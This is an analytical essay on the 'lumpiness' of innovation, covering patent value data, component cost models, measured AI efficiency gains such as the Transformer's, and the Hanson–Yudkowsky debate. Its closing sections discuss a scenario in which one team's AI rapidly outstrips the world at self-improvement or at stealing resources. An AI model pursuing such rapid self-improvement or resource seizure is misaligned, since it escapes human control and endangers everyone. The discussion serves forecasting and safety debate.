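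The two models have different implications for the number of patents. If each record is a constant percentage improvement, constant growth requires a constant number of records a year. If records are getting smaller, their number has to rise. Kortum could cite the roughly 40,000 US patents granted to domestic inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones replied that by 2019 the patent office was granting 390,000 a year, 186,000 of them to domestic inventors. Economic growth had not risen in proportion. Breakthrough patents, which Kelly and colleagues identify from the wording of patents, had increased more than twentyfold over a century.

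Part of the disagreement is about which patents to count. Kortum left out foreign inventors because their patents mostly result from research done elsewhere, while Jones included them because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they come from. Changes in patent law may also mean that a patent from 2020 represents a smaller advance than one from 1980. To reduce that problem, Jones looked at 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge in patenting, and found that patenting had grown in 121 of them. The number of breakthrough patents, however, collapsed during the Second World War, stayed fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002, rather than growing at a steady exponential rate.

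Jones's model has thin tails, so it predicts that differences in productivity between products shrink over time, as does the lead of the best producer over the second best. But real companies continue to differ widely. Jones treats this as a sign that the differences have some other source, whereas the power law explains them without a further assumption. The patent counts are only moderate evidence for small, shrinking steps, because they measure how often records arrive, not how large they are.

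Estimates of the step size are also indirect. In Kortum's model, the average logarithmic step, 1/α, equals the percentage rise in productivity that goes with a 1 percent rise in the stock of past research. He reported that statistical estimates of this number are generally below 0.1, which implies a tail index α above 10. At α = 10, the median record would improve performance by about 7 percent, and only one in a thousand would double it. This tail is much thinner than the one Silverberg and Verspagen found for the money value of inventions, which has an index of 0.6 to 1.

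The figure is uncertain because, with the estimated values, research accounts for only 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth. If research accounted for all of it, the steps would have to be five to ten times larger, and the tail index could be as low as 1 or 2. Most of the gap between technical improvement and money value may therefore be real, but its size can't be determined from these estimates.

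### Costs spread over many components

Most technologies consist of many parts, and an invention usually improves only one of them. Suppose a machine costs €100, one component accounts for 5 percent of that, and an invention makes the component ten times cheaper. The component's cost falls from €5 to 50 cents, which lowers the machine's cost by only 4.5 percent, to €95.50.

In general, if a component has a share s of total cost and becomes f times cheaper, the whole becomes cheaper by a factor of

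1 / (1 − s + s/f).

| Component's share of cost | Whole, if the component becomes 10 times cheaper | Whole, if the component becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times cheaper | 1.05 times cheaper |
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

The last column shows the most that any invention can achieve by improving one component. For a small component, this limit is so low that the size of the advance hardly matters. Each advance also leaves less to gain from the next. After the tenfold advance, the component makes up only about half a percent of the machine's cost, so a second tenfold advance would save less than half a percent.

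The formula shows how much one advance can do, while McNerney and colleagues modelled how a whole design improves over many attempts. In their model, changing one component of the design affects the costs of d components, including its own. At each attempt, engineers pick a component at random, try new costs for it and everything it affects, and keep the change only if the combined cost of those components falls. A change that affects more components is less likely to lower their combined cost, so progress is slower.

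After many attempts, cost is proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γd is 3, halving the cost takes eight times as many attempts, and each doubling of the attempts cuts the cost by about 20 percent. This rate matches the typical curve for aircraft and other products, if output is a fair stand-in for the number of attempts. Interactions between components change the speed of progress, but the number of components doesn't affect the exponent.

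The number of components does affect how smooth the curve is. In the simplest case, with no interactions and γ = 1, a component's cost varies between runs by about as much as its average. The total cost varies by about 10 percent with 100 independent components of equal average cost, and by about 50 percent with four.

In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs with seven components, 50,000 times each. In one design, four components tied as the slowest to improve, and the cost fell fairly steadily in every run. In another, one component improved much more slowly than the rest. The cost stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply on the rare occasions when an attempt improved that component.

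For this reason, a technology's progress can become jumpier over time. Suppose one component's cost falls with the square root of the number of attempts and another's with the fourth root, as the exponents in that second design imply. If they start out equal, then after 10,000 attempts the first costs a hundredth of what it did and the second a tenth. The slower component's share of their combined cost has risen from 50 to 91 percent, so almost all further progress depends on it.

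The component arithmetic is as reliable as its cost shares, but the explanation of the curve's slope is more speculative. McNerney and colleagues proposed testing that explanation by comparing how fast technologies had improved with how densely their parts interact, though this requires an independent measure of how hard single components are to improve. Their model also assumes that engineers search at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts.

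### Follow-up work and gradual adoption

The first version of an invention is seldom the best, and later improvements can spread a large advance over decades. Fluid catalytic cracking, which refiners started using in 1942, breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol, using a fine catalyst powder that flows like a liquid. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, it was at first no more profitable to run than the processes refiners already had. Realising its potential took fifty years of improvements, none as original as the first idea.

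If those improvements had cut costs by 2 percent a year, costs would have fallen 64 percent over fifty years. The original invention would then have produced no visible change in the performance curve in 1942, only a steady slope over the next five decades.

*Managing process innovation through incremental improvements* (1994) calculated the present value of the returns on original innovations and on incremental improvements in refining, and found that the improvements had returned more. The comparison covers financial returns, not cost per barrel. It also leaves open how much credit the original idea deserves, since later engineers would have had nothing to improve without the fluidised catalyst.

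Samuel Hollander studied thirty years of Du Pont's detailed cost records for several of its rayon plants and concluded in 1965 that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the gains in efficiency. This suggests that increases in plant size were not the main source of the gains, but the proportion combines minor technical changes with major ones.

Some theories of economic growth include this pattern. In *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations* (Akcigit and Kerr, 2012), an occasional major advance opens a new cluster of technology, and companies follow it with smaller and smaller improvements until the next major advance. Suppose a major advance raises quality by 20 percent and each follow-up brings 80 percent of the gain before it, so that the first adds 16 percent and the second 12.8 percent. Ten follow-ups together nearly double quality. The major advance is the largest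 single step but accounts for only about a fifth of the total gain, measured in logarithms.

In the model, companies also improve their own products in steps of a fixed size, which smooths the path further. Akcigit and Kerr found that smaller companies produce relatively more of the major inventions, while large companies concentrate on refining what they already sell. The numbers above are illustrative, and the model assumes that follow-ups shrink.

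Adoption takes time too. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, describes an innovation as a combination of many activities, from raising capital and acquiring plant to hiring workers and developing markets. If a new process cuts costs by 30 percent and spreads evenly through an industry over 15 years, the average cost falls by 2 to 3 percent a year. The best plant's cost falls by the whole 30 percent at once, so a curve of typical performance is smoother than a curve of records even when both describe the same events.

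Many historical curves, including those for solar cells and transistors, use prices, which may be smoother or rougher than costs. If only one company can make a product for half the old cost, it may keep its price just below that of its rivals. A curve based on prices would then not show the saving until rivals catch up or the patent expires, when the price may fall abruptly.

### When one invention shows in the curve

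These explanations depend on conditions that don't always hold. The component argument fails if a single component makes up most of the cost. By the formula above, an invention that makes a component with share s of the cost free makes the whole 1 / (1 − s) times cheaper. To match ten years of ordinary progress at 5 percent a year, a factor of 1.63, a single invention has to work on a component, or a group of components, with at least 39 percent of the cost.

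The argument also needs a measure that adds up across components. McNerney and colleagues modelled cost, and noted that their model applies to any other measure with this property. Some measures are products rather than sums. The capacity of an optical fibre, for example, is the number of wavelengths it carries times the data rate on each, so a tenfold increase in the number of wavelengths raises capacity tenfold, even if the necessary equipment is a small part of the system's cost.

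Averaging over many lines of search smooths a performance curve only if the lines advance independently. An invention that improves hundreds of products at once, as the electric motor did, would move all of them together, although companies might need decades to redesign their factories around it. A curve that follows one narrow measure, such as the highest temperature at which a material superconducts, will be jumpy simply because it averages over few lines.

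A new principle can replace the whole design, in which case the old cost shares no longer matter. After the Second World War, American refiners abandoned the main techniques of the 1930s for a range of mostly catalytic processes, as *Factors Affecting US Petroleum Refining* (1973) describes. The first version of one of these, fluid catalytic cracking, was only about as profitable as what it replaced. This is probably common, because companies have reason to adopt a new principle as soon as it is slightly better than the old one, which by then has had decades of improvement. The switch then changes the slope of the curve but doesn't cause a jump, which would require the first usable version to be far ahead.

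The search models help identify such cases. *Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976), an earlier model of the same type, treats applied research as drawing from a distribution and basic research as shifting that distribution or discovering new ones. If ideas followed a power law with α = 10, only one record in ten billion would be at least ten times as good as the previous one. A tenfold jump in such a technology would therefore be strong evidence that researchers had started searching somewhere new, and earlier steps would have been a poor guide to its size.

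Thresholds are another exception, because follow-up work cannot spread out the gains from an advance that delivers nothing until it is complete. A nuclear chain reaction needs a minimum quantity of fissile material, and a bomb with less releases almost no nuclear energy. The atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki weighed about 4.7 tonnes and released as much energy as 21,000 tonnes of TNT, more than 4,000 times its own weight in TNT. The best chemical explosives of the time released less than twice as much energy as TNT. Explosive energy per kilogram therefore rose more than two-thousandfold in one step, because no intermediate version could have filled the gap.

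Silverberg and Verspagen's percolation model, described earlier, produces milder thresholds, where one missing technology holds back a whole design. Whether a performance curve jumps when that technology arrives depends on what the curve measures. The work that led to the missing technology may have improved related technologies for years, and a curve for one of those would have risen gradually.

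## The measured sizes of individual advances in AI

Artificial intelligence is one of the few fields where researchers can directly measure the technical improvement from a single idea. They train one model with the idea and another without it, then compare how much computation each needs to reach the same performance. In these experiments one advance is far larger than the rest, but its size depends on how much computation the developer has available.

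### Measuring one method

An *algorithmic efficiency gain* is the factor by which a method cuts the computation needed for a given result. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. If an old method needs 10^17 operations to train a model to a certain standard and a new one needs 5 × 10^16, the gain is 2.

Researchers isolate the effect of one method with an experiment called an ablation. They remove the method from a modern system or put its older equivalent back, retrain the model, and count how many more operations it needs to reach the same loss. The loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.

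In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablations on a model with only 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They tested 14 options for five kinds of component, tried several learning rates for each, and compared the variants at the lowest loss that all of them could reach.

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
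| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, as the rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, as the function that transforms signals inside a layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation, as the way of rescaling | 1.09 |
| Any of three schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

They also took from the literature a gain of up to 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Most of the methods they reviewed bring gains below 1.5, and a few approach or exceed 2.

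Multiplying such figures together exaggerates their joint effect. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four components at once to recreate an early version of the same design. The modern version was 1.33 times as efficient as the early one, while the separate gains multiplied to 3.55. They compare reversing a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T.

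*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson 2025) reports a similar result from another small test, a combined gain of about 3.5 from three methods on a model with 165 million parameters. One of the three, FlashAttention, does the same calculation faster, so part of the 3.5 is a saving in time and not in operations. Josephson also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said that companies often find gains of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. Amodei gave no counts, so his remark can't show how heavy the tail is.

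### From LSTMs to Transformers

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from data on hundreds of past language models that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The gains from the methods in the table are far too small to explain this total. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the rest with two larger changes.

One advance was replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer, introduced in 2017, lets each word draw directly on all the words before it.

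The other change was a correction to how developers divided computation between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the computation build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally, in this case by roughly 3.2 times each. Researchers call the newer rule Chinchilla scaling, after the model that Hoffmann's team trained.

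To see how these changes behave at different scales, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They fitted a curve to each family and extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their estimate for a typical notable model in 2023. They calculated the gain from the change in allocation rule using published formulas, without training models under the two rules.

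| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Correcting the balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Efficiency gains multiply, so each advance's share of the total is calculated from logarithms. The natural logarithm of the Transformer's 352-fold gain is 5.86, which is 72 percent of 8.12, the natural logarithm of the total 3,360-fold gain. The other gains multiply to slightly less than 10.

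The Transformer is a good candidate for an outlier. The reconstructed total covers seven advances, counting each component change separately. If their sizes followed the power law in the previous section's record model, the largest would account for about 37 percent of the logarithmic gain on average, and would reach the Transformer's 72 percent only about once in 300 cases. The reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's. If one unidentified advance made up the difference, the Transformer's share would fall to 59 percent, and a share at least that large would occur about once in 60 cases.

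### Why the gain grows with computation

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 on their text. Above that floor, the loss after C operations followed these curves:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- early Transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as computation grows. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of operations an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with C operations. The ratio of that number to C grows in proportion to C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33, so each tenfold increase in computation roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

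| Operations used to train the Transformer | Multiple an LSTM would need for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | about 13 |
| 10^18 | about 60 |
| 10^20 | about 270 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | about 1,300 |

The last figure is the product of the 352 and 3.7 in the earlier table, because the curves are based on the better balance between model size and data.

Small and large developers therefore see very different rates of progress. For a model trained with 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms may be worth only about a 20-fold increase in computation. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have brought about a 32-fold increase over the same period.

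The gain from rebalancing depends on scale even more strongly. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, it is about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.7 at the 2023 level and about 18 at 10^24. A developer at 10^20 operations would have had little reason to notice the mistake. These figures assume that developers followed the older rule, but for many models it is unknown whether they did.

An idea that helps more at larger scale can produce a smooth curve of efficiency gains long after its discovery. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 compute levels; Ho's estimate for the same change is 60. As developers trained with more computation each year, that advantage kept growing without any new idea. In the extrapolation, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts Transformers grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice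 that of ordinary Transformers.

But a 77-fold gain is large even as a first step. At Ho's average rate of 2.83-fold a year, it equals about four years of progress. That average can't show whether a jump of that size took place, because Ho's method assumed steady exponential growth. Ho says this in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 article from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

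### How far to trust the 352

The biggest weakness is how far the curves are extrapolated. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations and that the curves extend about five orders of magnitude further. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction and kept the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to almost 36,000. Ho's article describes an earlier version of the results, in which the total gain was more than 20,000 at 10^23 operations. The revised curves imply about 7,000 at that scale.

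The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers but have done little work on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues did tune both, and found that LSTMs improved markedly without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They acknowledge that better settings could still narrow the gap between the two models. Plain gradient descent once looked much worse than newer optimizers for training Transformers, until later work found settings that nearly closed that gap.

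The comparison also replaces an entire network design. The 352 therefore measures the combined effect of several ideas introduced together, and the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Other estimates support a large gain at moderate scales. Josephson's team estimated that the Transformer brought a gain of 10 to 50 times, and the largest of the other gains they estimated also depended on scale. There is good evidence that the Transformer's gain was in the tens, but much weaker evidence that it reached the hundreds by 2023.

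### The cost of finding an advance

If the ideas with the largest gains show their full effect only at large scale, finding them might also take the most computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 methods used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, it adds up the operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and records the capacity of the hardware used.

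The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a machine with eight graphics processors. The paper that introduced RMSNorm, which brought a gain of 1.09 in Gundlach and colleagues' test, used more than three times as many. The amount of computation used to develop a method was a poor guide to its value in this case. According to the fitted curves, the Transformer was already dozens of times more efficient than an LSTM at the scale of those first experiments, so its inventors did not need a huge amount of computation to see that it worked.

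Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no operations to develop, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation. The number of operations used to develop the others grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett estimates that about half of the methods could still have been developed if every project had been limited to the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model.

These compute estimates are incomplete because papers rarely report failed experiments and Barnett did not count the earlier work each method built on. He also didn't measure the size of the gains, so his data can't show whether methods that took more compute to develop are usually better. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. A list of adopted methods doesn't show how many such methods researchers tried at small scale and dropped.

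### What follows a breakthrough

A large advance may also change what researchers look for next. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unevenly the field's attention was spread among them. On a scale from 0 (equal attention to every keyword) to 1 (all attention on one), this unevenness stayed near 0.26 until 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, and rose to 0.33 within eight years. Of almost 919,000 moves by researchers from one subfield to another, 54 percent ended in AI.

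To track ideas, Lu and colleagues counted each noun that appeared in at least ten abstracts in two consecutive years. They called a noun new when it first met that standard and dead after three years below it. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, and again after the Transformer, then declined each time. The number of active nouns also rose to a higher ceiling after each breakthrough and later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. The decline after large language models seems to have begun earlier in the cycle, but they say the period since 2022 is too short to be sure. They found a similar cycle in structural biology.

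Nouns are a rough measure of ideas. A product name can count as a new idea, and the word for a useful method can fall out of use once everyone takes the method for granted. The study also did not measure efficiency, so it does not show whether the methods found after each breakthrough brought smaller gains. But if researchers do crowd into one design, the field has fewer independent lines of search, and by the reasoning of the previous section its progress should be less smooth.

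### Better data and reasoning training

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text fixed, so they left out improvements in data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested these in a September 2026 experiment, which the Dwarkesh Podcast published as *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one publicly known training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 operations, the gain was 12.0 from better data and 3.7 from better recipes.

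The two gains overlap, as in the ablations. Their product is about 44, but the joint improvement was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. The test also favours data because small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, and Patel and Han think filtering may matter less for large ones. The data gain came from many changes in how people collected and filtered web pages, so it isn't a second outlier like the Transformer.

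The best candidate since 2023 is *reasoning training*, in which a model learns through trial and reward to work through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first widely known example. Epoch AI estimated its size in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by a method that works as follows:

1. Plot the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models on a test against the computation used to train them, and fit an S-shaped curve.
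2. Find o1's score on the curve, and read off how much computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach it.
3. Divide that by the computation used for GPT-4o, the ordinary model on which o1 was probably based.

On GPQA, a test of postgraduate-level science questions, the gain was about 9. Across several tests and pairs of models, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20 percent more training computation than their ordinary counterparts.

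This gain is not directly comparable with the Transformer's, because reasoning models also use more computation to answer each question. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasoned at length. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that about half of the gain came from training and half from the longer answers. About a tenth of the tests showed essentially no improvement, and the largest gains were in areas such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

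A very high gain can also result from leaving some computation out of the calculation. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training computation. That is a gain of more than 30-fold, but only for someone who already has the larger model.

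### A new method on a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines language models' scores on many tests into one number, shows how much a new method stands out from general progress. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024, was the best model until OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September. In Epoch AI's table of models, o1-preview scores 135.8, with a 90 percent interval from 132.2 to 139.3, and o1-mini scores 136.6. The best score has since risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview would take about five months, or anywhere from two to eight given the interval. It took twelve weeks, which put the best score only about two months ahead of the later trend.

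The effect was clearer by December, when the full version of o1 scored 142.7, which was 7.5 points above the best model without reasoning training. That gap equals about six months of progress at the later trend, or 15 months at the rate of 6 points a year that Epoch AI found among models without reasoning training. According to Epoch AI, o1 led the index for a little over three months, the second-longest lead, behind GPT-4's. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

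The effect of reasoning training is easier to see in the rate of progress than in any single advance. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives a rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The timing doesn't quite fit reasoning training as the cause, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the change in April, five months before o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an online discussion of a similar break in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, raises the same objection and notes that several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster trend. Something besides reasoning training probably contributed to the acceleration.

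Whether AI progress appears to have sped up also depends on the type of test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, in which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

The index also gives a rough check on the size of the reasoning gain. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training computation, so a given efficiency gain should add a fixed number of points. Before 2024, training computation grew about 4.1-fold a year and efficiency perhaps 3-fold, or about 12-fold together. If that growth produced the 8 points a year, a tenfold gain is worth about 7 points, close to o1's lead of 7.5 over ordinary models. The match is partly luck, because the estimates for reasoning training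 range from 1 to 100 and the efficiency rate is uncertain.

By the same conversion, a gain of 352 equals about 19 points. If a method that much better than the Transformer appeared tomorrow and delivered its full gain in its first version, the index would rise by about as much as it does in 16 months at the recent rate.

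## Whether a single AI insight could be an extreme outlier

The inventors of the Transformer published their design, so every developer could use an advance that made training dozens of times more efficient. Even a very large insight puts one developer far ahead only if that developer can use it quickly and keep it from others.

### Size, speed and secrecy

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes how this might happen, mainly to argue against it. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the scenario, in which a small team with tiny resources finds a big innovation in the architecture, or overall design, of AI software. The improved system helps the team find several related innovations, and within days to months it is better than the rest of the world put together at stealing resources or at making itself smarter.

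Hanson pointed out that this scenario requires a very powerful set of undiscovered innovations, which one team could find first and keep secret for long enough. This means the innovations would also have to take effect quickly.

Suppose an insight eventually makes training 100 times as efficient, and follow-up work delivers that gain at a steady percentage rate over three years. Rivals who learn of the insight later have to do the same follow-up work.

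| Eventual gain | Time to full effect | Rivals learn of it after | Finder's largest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | None | 6 months | 100-fold |
| 100-fold | 3 years | 6 months | 2.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 3 years | 3 years | 100-fold |
| 5-fold | None | 6 months | 5-fold |

A fivefold gain that works immediately gives a bigger lead than a hundredfold gain that takes three years to develop and leaks after six months.

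Patent data are evidence only about how large an outlier could be. Patent offices publish a description of each invention they protect, so inventions kept secret never enter the data. The values in surveys and licence records are mostly totals over many years, so they don't show how soon an invention took effect. Even on size, patents are only an analogy, because their monetary value depends on the market as well as the idea.

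Evidence on speed and secrecy has to come from the AI industry. On Epoch AI's capability index, the median lead since early 2024 has lasted about seven weeks. That is only a rough guide to how long insights stay secret, since the index covers released models and rivals can also catch up by a different method.

### Hanson's case for many small advances

In 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued about whether one AI system could race ahead of all the others. Much of the dispute was about *lumpiness*, the degree to which progress arrives in a few large pieces instead of many small ones. In a 2018 blog post, Hanson argued that a single team could jump far ahead only if AI progress were unusually lumpy. He wrote that researchers usually find most of the value of innovation in many small advances, and that computer science and AI had so far followed the same pattern.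 He accepted exceptions such as nuclear weapons.

Hanson gave another example in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. A graph of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 isn't perfectly smooth, but its biggest jumps are a small fraction of the total improvement. He added that a big idea usually needs many small ideas to go with it before it works, which spreads its effect over time. The fifty years of improvements to fluid catalytic cracking fit that description.

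Later evidence counts against one of his supporting claims. *The Age of Em* said that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to AI performance in 60 years of research. The Transformer appeared a year later, and Gundlach and colleagues credit it with most of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct. Muehlhauser also agreed with a reader who checked the book's sources and found that they supported its confident assertions less strongly than the wording suggested.

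### Many small advances and a valuable minority

Hanson's claim that most value lies in many small innovations can be true even though a small minority of patents holds most of the value, because that minority still contains many patents. Among a million patents, as an earlier section showed, the top tenth can hold most of the value while the single largest holds less than 1 percent. Hanson's claim holds if "small" means small compared with the total value, but not if it means ordinary, since ordinary patents hold only a small part of the value.

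Patent data also leave out the many minor improvements that nobody patents, and counting those would make the largest invention's share smaller still.

The number of advances matters too, since the largest of only 100 patents can hold about a fifth of the value. AI could resemble a field with many advances or one with few. It has thousands of published methods, but the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed came from only seven advances, and the Transformer contributed far more than any of the others. Their list omits smaller improvements, so it makes the gains look more concentrated than they were, but the gains still fit the locomotive graph poorly.

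In a further objection, *Lumpiness*, a page on a personal wiki, asks whether power laws are already lumpy, and whether the argument for a sudden jump would hold even if AI were only as lumpy as other fields. The argument could hold, since ordinary heavy-tailed fields occasionally produce an enormous advance. But Hanson's scenario requires one team to outdo the whole world, so the advance has to be large compared with everything all the other developers have, not just compared with a typical advance.

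### Citations as a test of lumpiness

Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's theory might be impossible to refute before the world ended. Hanson replied that seeing an unusual distribution of citations in recent machine-learning research could change his mind.

He relied on a review in *Science*, which reported that citations follow nearly the same distribution in most disciplines once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year. A paper with 40 citations in a field that averages 20 scores 2, and so does a paper with 6 citations in a field that averages 3. The shared distribution is close to a lognormal.

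Dividing citation counts by a field's average removes differences in how often fields cite, but not differences in how unequally citations are spread among papers. Hanson reasoned that a field with lumpier progress should have more unequal citations. He thought the existing data would be enough to show this even if only machine learning had become lumpy, and only in the previous five years. He expected no large difference, but his post gives no citation counts for machine learning, so it doesn't test the prediction.

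The test would be sensitive to a general change. With a σ of 1.1, the value that Rodríguez Navarro and Brito used in their simulation, the top tenth of papers receive about 43 percent of citations and the top hundredth about 11 percent. If machine learning had a σ of 1.5, its top tenth would receive 59 percent. A sample of 10,000 papers would be enough to measure σ to within about 0.02.

In the 2019 interview, Hanson repeated that the inequality of citations was the same across fields and over time. Lu and colleagues' 2026 study of computer science found that attention became more unevenly spread among keywords after 2017. Hanson wanted to test a different quantity, the inequality of citations to individual papers, which can stay the same while a field concentrates on fewer topics.

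Even a clear result in Hanson's favour would be limited evidence, for three reasons. One is that citations attract more citations. If researchers in every field tend to cite what others have already cited, the fields' citation distributions could look alike even if the advances behind them differed greatly in size. The citation model in the same *Science* review includes this feedback.

Citations might also follow the rank of an advance instead of its size. Suppose the best method in one field is twice as good as the next, and in another field it is a thousand times as good. If authors cite the best method available, the two fields will have the same citation pattern. Hanson raised this possibility, but thought it would be surprising and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies between fields before accepting it. It is more plausible in machine learning, where authors routinely compare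 a new method with the current best one, however large or small its lead. Researchers could check by comparing the citations of each method's paper with the efficiency gain measured in ablation studies.

The test is also unsuited to finding a single outlier. If one paper in 100,000 described an advance a thousand times larger than any other, the σ of citations would hardly change.

Hanson later suggested that the distribution of patent values by topic might be more directly relevant. The studies in earlier sections disagree about how much that distribution differs between fields. In Schankerman's French renewal data, electronics patents are much more unequal in value than drug patents, but estimates from share prices and Deng's 2011 study show almost no difference between the two fields. These categories are also much broader than AI.

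### AlphaGo Zero, chimpanzees and cascades

Yudkowsky's main evidence from AI is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that plays the board game Go. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) notes that it ran on four of Google's specialised chips and learned without human games. It was superhuman after three days of playing against itself, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo. It was also simpler than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two.

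Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero went against two of Hanson's expectations. Hanson had expected accumulated human knowledge to be a barrier to rapid gains, but AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better. Hanson had also expected AI to depend on components from many specialised companies, but one laboratory had done most of the work. Yudkowsky added that in two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human, without any AI improving its own design. He admitted that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo.

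Go is an unusually favourable case, because a program can generate unlimited practice by playing itself, and the rules tell it who won. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, and also acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI. Hanson replied that simple computer tools had long been superhuman at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists. He was asking whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that a large, fast jump can occur in one task, but weak evidence about a jump in many tasks at once.

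Yudkowsky cites human evolution as an example of breadth. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their genes and separated only a few million years ago, yet humans can do a vast range of things that chimpanzees can't. He attributes this to an improvement in brain architecture. Hanson attributed it to the one-time gain of being able to pass on knowledge through culture. In 2019 he added that research on human uniqueness pointed to several modest changes in the brain, and that evidence of important architectural differences would influence his view.

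Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection to the comparison. He argues that evolution did not select chimpanzees for doing science or building machines, so there was no pressure to produce mediocre versions of those abilities first. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should reach the mediocre versions earlier. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that a small change in design can greatly widen abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. That seems right about what is possible, but we can't tell from a single case how often it happens.

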